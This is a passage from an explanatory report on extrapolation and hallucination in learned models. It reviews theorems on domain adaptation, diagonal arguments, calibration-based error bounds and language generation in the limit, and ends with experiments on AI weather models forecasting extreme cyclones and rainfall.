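The same bias produces perfect predictions when the true function is linear. For a linear function of d inputs, Xu and colleagues proved that 2d examples are enough if one lies on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular directions. A network trained on them gives the correct answer for every possible input, however far away. Learning from finite data therefore doesn't always lead to mistakes beyond the data. However, this is an idealised case, and every example has a true answer attached,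 which isn't the case for a language model's training text.

If the examples are random instead of carefully chosen, they have to cover every direction from the origin. Networks did much worse when, during training, one input was constant or some inputs always had the same sign. Xu and colleagues compare this with a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of animal and background are missing.

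Developers can change a network's bias by changing its design. Networks built from tanh units, for example, extrapolated well when the true function was tanh but not otherwise. Xu and colleagues also found that networks can extrapolate on tasks such as finding the shortest path if their design contains the right non-linear step, such as taking a minimum. This works only if someone knows the step or finds it by searching through many designs.

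Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs. As they made the photographs less like the training data, for example by adding noise, the network's predictions drifted towards a constant. This was usually close to the best guess that someone could make without seeing the input at all:

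$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i)$$

For a classifier trained on ten equally common kinds of object, the best guess without seeing the input is a probability of 10 per cent for each. Kang and colleagues found, across eight datasets and three loss functions, that predictions drifted toward this kind of guess as inputs became less familiar. Shrinking outputs alone would not explain the drift, because some of the networks also estimated their own uncertainty, and those estimates grew on unfamiliar inputs.

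Their explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds mainly to the few patterns of activity that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal fades from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which training tends to set near the best guess possible without seeing the input. One exception to this drift was adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network.

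A network can follow a straight line on some unfamiliar inputs and settle on a constant on others, probably because the inputs differ in kind. Xu and colleagues made their inputs larger and larger along a fixed direction, whereas a rotated photograph is about as large as the original but points in an unfamiliar direction. A ReLU network with no constant terms gives ten times the output for ten times the input, so even a faint signal grows with the input.

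Kang and colleagues also showed that developers can choose what the network drifts towards. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best reward prediction without seeing the image is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers never abstained. This is evidence against the claim that training on finite data leads to confident errors whatever the developers reward. But Kang and colleagues can't yet predict when the drift will occur, and they tested text only on a classification task, so the result may not carry over to models that write sentences.

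### When error outside the training range can shrink to zero

Standard theory is less encouraging about inputs that differ from the training data. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides, gives a typical bound for a rule ĥ that a learner picks using n training examples:

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat h) \le \min_{h} R_{\text{train}}(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + \mathbb{E}\,|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{test}}| + d_{TV}$$

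Here C is a constant, V measures how rich the set of candidate rules is, and the two f's are the true rules in training and in use. The last term is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. More data shrinks only the second term. If all the new inputs lie outside the training support, the last term equals 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent.

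The bound includes a penalty because it assumes nothing about how the truth behaves away from the training data. Other versions assume that the true and learned functions have limited slopes, as in the earlier example of a curve that had to lie between 3 and 9. This assumption makes the penalty smaller for inputs near the training data, but the penalty still doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) removes the penalty by assuming much more about the true function, namely that it is holomorphic. This means that near every point the function equals a power series, even when the inputs are complex numbers. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are holomorphic, and so are the solutions of many physical equations as functions of the equations' parameters.

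If two holomorphic functions agree exactly on a short interval, they must agree everywhere that both extend. If house prices had to be a holomorphic function of size, any change to the prices above 200 square metres would also change some below. This is also why sine and its polynomial imitation had to differ slightly inside the training window.

In practice, this rigidity isn't enough, because a tiny error inside the window can become enormous outside it. Suppose someone fits a polynomial of degree n between −1 and 1 and uses it out to ω. Adcock and colleagues give a bound on how much an error can grow:

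$$n\left(\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}\right)^n$$

For degree 10 this is about 840 at ω = 1.1 and about 5 million at ω = 2. A higher degree improves the fit inside the window but lets errors grow more outside it. Which effect is larger depends on how far the function stays holomorphic. For instance, 1/(x + 3) is holomorphic everywhere except at x = −3, so for any ω below 3, the fit improves faster than the errors can grow as the degree rises, at least if the data are exact.

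Their main theorem covers functions of many inputs, even infinitely many, that become smoother in the later inputs. With high probability, the largest error anywhere in a box that extends beyond the training data is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p}$$

plus a term for noise. Here m is the number of examples, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that can be smaller for smoother functions. If p is one half, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, apart from the logarithm. Without noise it goes to zero, even if every test input lies outside the training range. If the box is wider than the training range by the same modest factor in every input, the error falls as fast as it does inside.

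Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on a standard six-input test function that describes an electrical circuit. When they widened the range of each input by 30 per cent, about four in five test inputs fell outside the training range. The error still fell as the number of training points, m, grew, but in proportion to m^−0.19 instead of m^−0.4. At those rates, halving the error takes about 38 times as much data, compared with about 6 times inside the training range.

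The theorem's networks are specially constructed, and whoever builds them must know roughly how far the new inputs will extend. Adcock and colleagues call holomorphy a strong assumption. It is plausible for a circuit but not for many of the facts people ask language models about. For example, whether a court case exists doesn't vary smoothly with its name.

A different assumption suits questions that combine familiar parts. For example, each entry in a table might be a number for its row times a number for its column. If the top row is 2, 4 and the bottom row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. Netanyahu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the truth is a sum of such products and the training data cover enough of the table. If the training error is small enough, the error on the missing combinations is at most a constant times the training error.

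They use the same idea for inputs outside the training range. If the training data contain houses of 50 to 200 square metres, a house of 300 is outside that range, but it can be described as 110 square metres larger than a house of 190. The data include houses of 190 square metres and pairs of houses that differ by 110, but no house that is 110 larger than one of 190. The unfamiliar size becomes an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, and the prediction is reliable only if prices have the product structure.

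### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They consider interventions that alter a variable without regard to the others, such as fixing its value, and random mixtures of these interventions. They measure the agent's regret, how far its expected reward falls below the best possible.

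They prove that if an agent has zero regret under all these changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward, including which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. The theorem covers almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error roughly proportional to the regret.

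A small example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent bets on whether a lamp is on and wins a point if it is right. The lamp is normally on 20 per cent of the time, so the agent should bet on "off". Suppose that with probability q someone forces the lamp on. The chance that it is on becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An onlooker who sees the agent change its bet at that value of q can calculate the original 20 per cent. The onlooker can then repeat the test with a wall switch fixed in the "up" position. If the agent now changes its bet at a different value of q, the switch affects the lamp.

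Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, but can work out what to do from knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

A learner that sees only correlations between a symptom and a disease generally can't tell which causes the other, even from infinitely many records. A robust agent's decisions would have to reflect the direction of causation, so no training method can guarantee robustness from those records alone. The agent would need experimental data or a further assumption, such as a restriction on how causes produce their effects.

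The theorem's condition is very demanding because the agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with more limited robustness would need only part of the causal model. Their proof doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment. It is hard to know what follows for language models, whose training text includes reports of experiments as well as correlations. The theorem describes what a robust model would have to contain, but it doesn't show that any existing model is robust.

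### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

All these positive results need assumptions, so it matters how weak the assumptions can be. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider a learner that has training examples with answers, and also inputs without answers from the new setting. They study three assumptions:

- The inputs in the two settings have similar distributions, as measured with the learner's own candidate rules.
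- At least one candidate rule does well in both settings.
- Any given input has the same correct answer in both settings.

They prove that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the other two together don't guarantee success for any learner.

An example shows why the second assumption matters. A learner knows that every odd-numbered house on a street has gas heating and must predict the heating in the even-numbered ones. Each of its candidate rules assigns gas to the houses up to a certain number and electric to the rest, or the reverse. Any such rule splits the odd and even houses in nearly the same way, so the two groups look alike, and each house has only one correct answer. Yet the even-numbered houses could all have electric heating, and the learner could not tell this from its data.

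One popular remedy is to train a network so that its internal features look the same in the training setting and the new one. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple counterexample to show that matching features and a low training error don't guarantee success in the new setting, because the network can give the same features to inputs that have opposite answers.

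Even with strong assumptions, a learner may need a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when a small list of candidate rules contains a perfect one for the new setting. But they also describe cases in which most of these examples can be inputs without answers, which are often much cheaper to collect.

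All these theorems are about guarantees, so they concern the worst case. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, agree that learning from a single training distribution and succeeding on a different one is "impossible in general". They also point out that in practice nobody expects an adversary to choose the new setting, and that a reasonable learner should do significantly better without one. The theorems therefore support the claim that accuracy beyond the training data isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how often a trained model will be wrong.

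## Theorems that some false answers cannot be avoided

Several researchers have tried to prove that every language model will give some false answers, however its developers build and train it. This is a stronger claim than that true answers aren't guaranteed. The theorems define models and errors differently, so they don't all support the same meaning of "must" in this report's title.

### A truth that contradicts every model on a list

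In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as any computer program that returns an answer to every possible input. Each input has exactly one correct answer, given by a ground truth function f. In training, the program receives inputs with their correct answers one at a time and may change after each, so the model passes through an endless series of states. It hallucinates with respect to f if it answers at least one input incorrectly in every one of these states. Any wrong answer counts, whether or not it is plausible, so a model avoids hallucination only if some finite amount of training makes it answer every input correctly.

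The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take any collection of models that a program can list one after another. Write every state of every model in a single list, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and do the same with the inputs s₀, s₁, s₂. Each state then has a row of answers. In this made-up example the answers are numbers:

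| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ | 4 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| h₂ | 9 | 2 | **6** | 5 |
| h₃ | 4 | 7 | 6 | **3** |
| Truth f | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The last row adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, so h₀ is wrong about s₀, h₁ is wrong about s₁, and so on. No state is right about everything. The result is stronger if the correct answer to each input sᵢ differs from the answers of all the states from h₀ to hᵢ. Each state hᵢ is then wrong about every input from sᵢ onwards, so h₀ is wrong about every input and every other state is wrong about all but finitely many.

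The states of a single model already form such a list, so for every model there is a truth it never fully learns. This includes a model that checks its own answers, because a program with a checking step is still a program. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument, mentioned in the previous section, works the same way.

This argument fixes the list of models first and then defines the truth so that each model gets something wrong. A program that isn't on the list computes the last row of the table, and that program is right about every input. The theorem therefore shows only that each model is wrong in some possible world, which is the no-guarantee claim again, and not that any particular model is wrong about ours. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is "a part of the real world", but this follows only if someone asks a model about the function that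 defeats it.

Better evidence comes from a list of hard problems whose answers don't depend on the model. No program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language of mathematics, follows from another, so a program that always answers yes or no must sometimes be wrong. A program can decide every statement of Presburger arithmetic, which deals with addition and order among whole numbers, but the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A model that always answers much faster than that will get some statements wrong.

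These examples do prove the existence claim for programs that always answer. But they apply to all software, whether or not it learned from data, so they don't depend on Armendariz's premise about finite training data. A model can also avoid these errors by declining to answer. Xu and colleagues reply that however often a model says "I don't know", once it answers a single question from outside its training data, some possible truth would make that answer false. That is correct, but again it doesn't show that the answer is false in the actual world.

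Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the argument to programs that make random choices, as language models do when they pick the next token. They add limits from uncomputable problems and information theory, and they treat a model that can look things up as having an "oracle" that lets it avoid these limits.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never come up

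Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the diagonal argument. They prove that there is a single truth about which every possible model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute this truth, since such a program would itself be a model without errors. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have almost no chance of coming up.

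Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter an error only about once in a million questions.

Their main theorem is that a certain training method can push the probability of an error below any chosen level, whatever the truth is. Under this method, the program memorises the answers in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. Almost all the questions users ask are below some length, and only finitely many questions are that short, so with enough data the program has already seen nearly everything users ask.

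The theorem assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. By the formula of Suzuki and colleagues, it also requires more than 10³⁴ examples for an alphabet of 27 characters, questions that rarely run past 20 characters and a target error rate of 1 per cent. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about the truth.

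This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, because it shows that infinitely many errors are compatible with any error rate above zero. But it doesn't show that errors will be rare on inputs beyond the training data, because the memorising program can answer only the questions in its training set.

### Finite inputs and an open world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that hallucination is inevitable but rejects the diagonal proof. One objection is that a real model's inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a large enough training set could include them all. This is possible in principle, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs of just 100 tokens, far more than any training set could include. A model can still be wrong about the inputs it hasn't seen.

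Another objection is that a question can have several good answers, and that "I don't know" isn't a false one. This seems stronger. By the formal definition, a model that never states a falsehood still hallucinates if it ever declines to answer. (In their discussion, Xu and colleagues do say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their definition makes no such exception.)

Bowen Xu offers a different argument, which starts by distinguishing three kinds of error. A model may contradict its own training data, which developers can fix in principle because the data are finite. It may be out of date, like someone who thinks the capital of China is still Chang'an, which Xu doesn't count as hallucination. Or it may generalise wrongly to a case its data don't cover. More data can reduce such errors in a "closed world", where past regularities continue to hold. In an "open world",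 tasks and circumstances have no limit and the future may not resemble the past. Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same hour every day, expects to be fed on the day the farmer kills it. Xu concludes that false generalisation is inevitable in an open world because nothing can guarantee that a generalisation will hold.

This is Hume's argument, as the paper acknowledges, and it has the same limit. To get from "nothing assures success" to "failure is inevitable", we need a further premise, for example that each new kind of situation has some minimum chance of error. If that chance were one in a thousand and the situations were independent, a model would have about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 of them without a mistake. The premise is plausible for a system that people use for everything, but it is an empirical claim that the open-world assumption doesn't include.

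The paper's remarks on abstention are more persuasive. A program that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2, and one that answers "I don't know" to everything outside its records is just a database. A model can avoid errors by refusing to generalise, but it then loses most of its usefulness.

### Deriving an error rate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues go beyond possible worlds and derive a minimum error rate in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), which grew out of the OpenAI research on hallucination mentioned in earlier sections. Their theorem applies to a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training. They assume, in the model's favour, that the training text contains no false statements.

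Their idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The set of all plausible texts is split into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. The training distribution p gives probability only to valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a text in E.

Now use the model to take a yes/no test. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random with equal chances. Count the model's verdict as "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E| and as "error" otherwise. If err_test is the share of wrong verdicts, then

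$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

Each error that the test accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. So it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_test.

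The other wrong verdicts are rejected valid texts. Let B be the set of all rejected texts and p(B) its probability in training. Since the training distribution contains no errors, the rejected valid texts make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that goes to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

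An example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text omits a certain person's birthday, and the model has learned only that a birthday is one of 365 dates. It gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the test rejects every date, including the right one. Half of the test's verdicts are wrong and δ is 0, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73 per cent.

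OpenAI points out that a model makes no errors if it always says "I don't know" or only repeats its training text. The bound permits the first kind of model because its δ can be large. If the training text states a date whenever it mentions a birthday, a model that always abstains has a δ of 1, and the bound drops below zero. But such a model fits the text very badly. If a model gives the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up lowers its training loss, so a well-fitted base model should have a small δ. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. They add that later training should make a model less calibrated in this sense, because it should teach the model to abstain where the training text would have named a date.

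### When a fifth of birthdays appear once

The same paper applies this bound to facts without any pattern, where each question has one correct answer that chance has picked independently of all the others. Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the share of them that are the only example to answer their question. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

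where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

If 20 per cent of birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears once, s is 0.2 and |E| is 364. With a billion statements and perfect calibration, the model's error rate on birthdays is at least 18.9 per cent. With a million statements, the third term is much larger and this lower bound falls to 7.7 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate at about s, so the bound for a billion statements is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

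The errors concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model could have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but these singletons help estimate how often unseen people come up. Suppose the training text has N statements, and any statement has a small probability q of being about a certain person. That person's expected contribution to s, the share of training statements about people who appear once, is q(1−q)^(N−1). The chance that the training text misses this person and the next statement is about them is q(1−q)^N, which is almost the same. Adding these up over everyone shows that s is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement is about somebody new. Kalai and colleagues credit this estimate to Alan Turing.

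The model can fail in this way even on questions drawn from the same distribution as its training text, and so within the support of that text. The new United Nations document in the first section also came from the training distribution, and there learning theory predicted success. That prediction depends on a limited list of candidate rules. If birthdays follow no pattern, every way of assigning dates to M people is a candidate, so there are 365^M candidates. The square-root bound in the previous section then allows an error rate of 100 per cent unless the examples outnumber the people by about three to one.

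For many kinds of text, the theorem forces few or no errors. Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so s is 0 and the bound gives no minimum. Spelling and grammar follow patterns a model can learn from other examples, so a good model passes the yes/no test on them and the bound requires few errors.

Other mistakes come from a poor choice of model. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time on average. A model that reads the whole sentence doesn't have this problem. Letter-counting errors are similar, because language models process tokens rather than letters.

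This theorem explains false citations, the lawyer's worry, less well than it explains false birthdays. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, such as publishers' pages and other people's references, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often invented references, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks may store titles less reliably than a database would. If the same is true of court cases, the theorem doesn't show that invented cases are unavoidable.

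Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to proving the frequency claim, because it gives a rate for an ordinary kind of question. But it applies only to base models that are close to calibrated, and only to facts with no pattern connecting them.

### Giving up calibration

Calibration matters less than one might expect. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what makes a model hallucinate in an earlier framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. There, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce, and everything else is a hallucination. The framework assumes that facts are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training text, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be a fact.

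Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that isn't in its training data. They prove that a model whose innovation rate is above zero will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. This is because the model can't make an unseen true statement more likely than an unseen false one. If one in a million unseen statements is a fact, then on average only a millionth of the model's new statements can be true. More data won't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

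This strong conclusion depends mostly on the equal-likelihood assumption, which rules out any pattern that links seen statements to unseen ones, much as the equal weighting of rules does in the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorem therefore applies much better to birthdays than to arithmetic, and it gives no error rate for a model whose new statements follow from a rule it has learned.

### Generating valid text without identifying the truth

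*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), from a different line of research, has a more optimistic result. It concerns a game between a learner and an adversary, who both know an infinite list of candidate "languages", each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, eventually showing them all. After each string, the learner must write one it hasn't yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid, meaning that it belongs to the chosen language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it writes is valid.

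Learning theorists had long studied a harder version, in which the learner must name the language. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that this is often impossible. Suppose the language is either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all those from some starting point up. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", and so on for ever. The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, but the learner never settles on the right answer.

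Writing valid numbers is much easier. Suppose the language is an evenly spaced sequence of whole numbers that continues upward forever, and the learner has seen 10 and 16. Whatever the spacing is, 22 and 28 must also belong. The learner can keep adding 6 forever without finding out which sequence it is.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some learner succeeds for every countable list of languages, meaning one that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, the learner looks at a growing initial part of the list and crosses out the languages that lack a string it has seen. A remaining language is "critical" if it lies inside every remaining language before it, so the critical languages are nested. The learner picks the last critical language it has found and writes an unseen string from it.

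This works because the true language eventually becomes critical and remains so. The learner rules out any earlier language that lacks a valid string when the adversary reveals that string. Once all such languages are ruled out, the last critical language is either the true language or a subset of it, so everything the learner writes is valid.

Armendariz's first two premises describe this learner well. It has only finitely many examples at any time and can't check its output against the truth, yet it eventually stops making mistakes. Finite data and a lack of feedback therefore don't imply endless errors. The result holds only if the truth is on the list and the adversary never reveals an invalid string. The learner also can't generally tell when it has made its last mistake, although for a finite list it makes none after a fixed number of examples.

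### What validity costs

The learner avoids invalid strings by writing from narrower and narrower subsets of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this narrowing is hard to avoid. If learners can't identify the language from examples, no generator that writes one token at a time can produce every unseen valid string and nothing else.

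The proof is by contradiction. We can always check whether a program that writes token by token could produce a given string. If the set of strings it could produce matched the true language exactly, a learner could compare that set with each candidate language on more and more strings and reject every candidate that didn't match. The learner would eventually identify the true language, which is impossible.

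The obstacle disappears if the learner also sees invalid strings, with each string labeled as valid or invalid. Any false candidate differs from the truth on some string, and the learner can rule that candidate out when it eventually sees the string's label. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback models get in later training may help for this reason. So in this setting, Armendariz's premise about access to truth affects how much a model can say without error, but not whether it can avoid error at all.

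Requiring a generator to cover the whole language is strict, so later papers measure how much of it a valid generator can cover. One measure puts the strings in a fixed order and tracks the fraction of the first n that the generator covers as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei showed in earlier work, which they recall in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), that a generator can always reach one half by this measure. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can use up half of the strings by revealing them first.

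An average of this kind can hide large gaps. If a generator covers every whole number except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for each k, its coverage approaches 100 per cent, but it leaves arbitrarily long gaps. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the lowest coverage in any large region, where nearby strings represent similar pieces of text. They prove that for some countable lists, every generator that eventually writes only valid strings must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

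In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) later worked out exactly how much local coverage is possible when the strings lie along a line. The maximum can be any value from 0 to one half, depending on the list. When strings have two or more coordinates, the best generator for one possible language may have to do worse on another, so its designer must choose which to favour.

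These are limits on what a valid generator can output. A model with such gaps omits some topics but gives no false answers, so the theorems support Armendariz only if users insist on an answer to everything.

### Minimum error rates for uncountable collections

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang study how often a learner must make mistakes if it is allowed to keep making them forever. They prove that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection of languages for which some learner achieves that rate and none does better. For one collection, every learner can face an adversary that prevents it from ever writing a valid string.

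In the extreme case, every infinite set of whole numbers is a permitted language. Each time the learner writes a number, the adversary reveals a different, unused number and never reveals the learner's. The revealed numbers form an infinite set, so they are a permitted language, and it contains nothing the learner wrote. As in the diagonal argument, the truth is constructed in response to the learner's answers.

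Such results require an uncountable collection of languages, one too large for any numbered list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that errors can eventually stop for every countable collection. There are only countably many computer programs, so an uncountable collection must include languages that no program can recognise. If some program could in principle separate valid strings from invalid ones, the set of valid strings belongs to a countable collection, and some rule for writing new strings eventually makes no errors, though the rule may be impossible to compute. We can therefore learn little about ordinary factual questions from these minimum error rates.

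The table sets out the main results and the reading of "must" that each supports. None of them proves the no-signal claim.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, diagonal argument | The truth may depend on the model | No guarantee: each model errs in some possible world |
| Xu and colleagues, undecidable problems | The program always answers yes or no | Existence: every such program is sometimes wrong |
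| Suzuki and colleagues | Vast, correct training data from the distribution that users' questions follow | Errors can be as rare as we like, even if there are infinitely many |
| Bowen Xu | The future may differ from the past | No guarantee |
| Kalai and colleagues | Near-calibrated base model; facts without a pattern | Frequency: an error rate of roughly the share of facts that appear once |
| Das and Srivastava | Facts are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts | Frequency: almost all new statements are false |
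| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | The truth is on a countable list; all examples are valid | Some learner eventually makes no more errors |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Valid examples only; learners can't identify the language | A token-by-token generator either errs or leaves out valid strings |
| Kleinberg and Wei | Certain countable lists | An eventually valid generator must leave large gaps |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Certain uncountable collections | Frequency: the lowest possible error rate can be any value above zero |

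## Tests in physics, weather and materials

The theorems so far don't establish how often an ordinary trained model goes wrong beyond its training data. Measuring this requires knowing the right answers there, and the natural sciences are a good source of them. For example, researchers can leave the strongest storms out of a weather model's training data, then compare its forecasts with storms that happened.

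### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. It forecasts several days ahead by using each prediction as the next input. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

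Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they trained other copies of the network on data with the same number of moments deleted at random but all the strong cyclones left in.

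The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, about Category 5. Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these fairly well, though the predicted cyclones were somewhat too weak, and the control did as well as the network trained on everything. The networks trained without strong cyclones did much worse. If the forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the predicted cyclone strengthened for about a day and then levelled off near 980 hPa. If the forecast began when the cyclone was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

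The problem did not show up in the usual accuracy scores. All these networks did about equally well on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths.

The training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because it kept storms outside the tropics, which often reach them. These examples did not help the networks with tropical cyclones, because tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that condensing water releases, while storms further from the equator work differently and have a looser link between pressure and wind.

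The networks did better when Sun and colleagues deleted strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These networks forecast that every test cyclone in that basin would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones, the forecasts were about as good as those of the network trained on all the data. A network could instead have learned separate rules for each ocean, since the inputs implicitly reveal the location. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer cyclone model, which was useful in five other basins after training on Western Pacific storms alone.

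The deletion experiment covers one fairly old network and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail similarly because they learn in the same way, but retraining those models from scratch to test this would have cost too much.

### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest total for that area in the training data of AI weather models was 33 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

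Sun and colleagues consider two explanations: the models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from equally heavy storms of the same kind in other places, which the researchers call translocation. To find out, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres but left the Dubai rainfall unchanged. The resulting model still predicted the winds and pressures of the Dubai storm correctly, but its rainfall forecast dropped to just above 30 millimetres.

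So the original forecast relied on storms in other regions. The Dubai storm was outside the range of local records but well within the range for the Northern Hemisphere, so the place and the kind of storm were both familiar and only their combination was new.

The test is weaker evidence about whether GraphCast could have extrapolated, because the altered data contained false rainfall figures rather than just omitting heavy storms. From those figures, the model could learn that a storm like Dubai's never brings much more than 30 millimetres. Any model that applied one rule everywhere would then have been wrong about Dubai. The cyclone experiment is better evidence because it deleted data without falsifying any.

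Sun and colleagues also point to the five heaviest storms of this kind from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 millimetres. GraphCast forecast between 30 and 60. This is a real weakness, but the edge of its training data can't be the cause, because those data included a storm with 126 millimetres. The forecasts were low partly because these models blur small-scale detail, especially several days ahead. A third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 one day ahead. Its training data were the same for both forecasts, so the low earlier forecast had more to do with blurring than with the lack of such rain in the training data for Dubai.

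### Record heat, cold and wind

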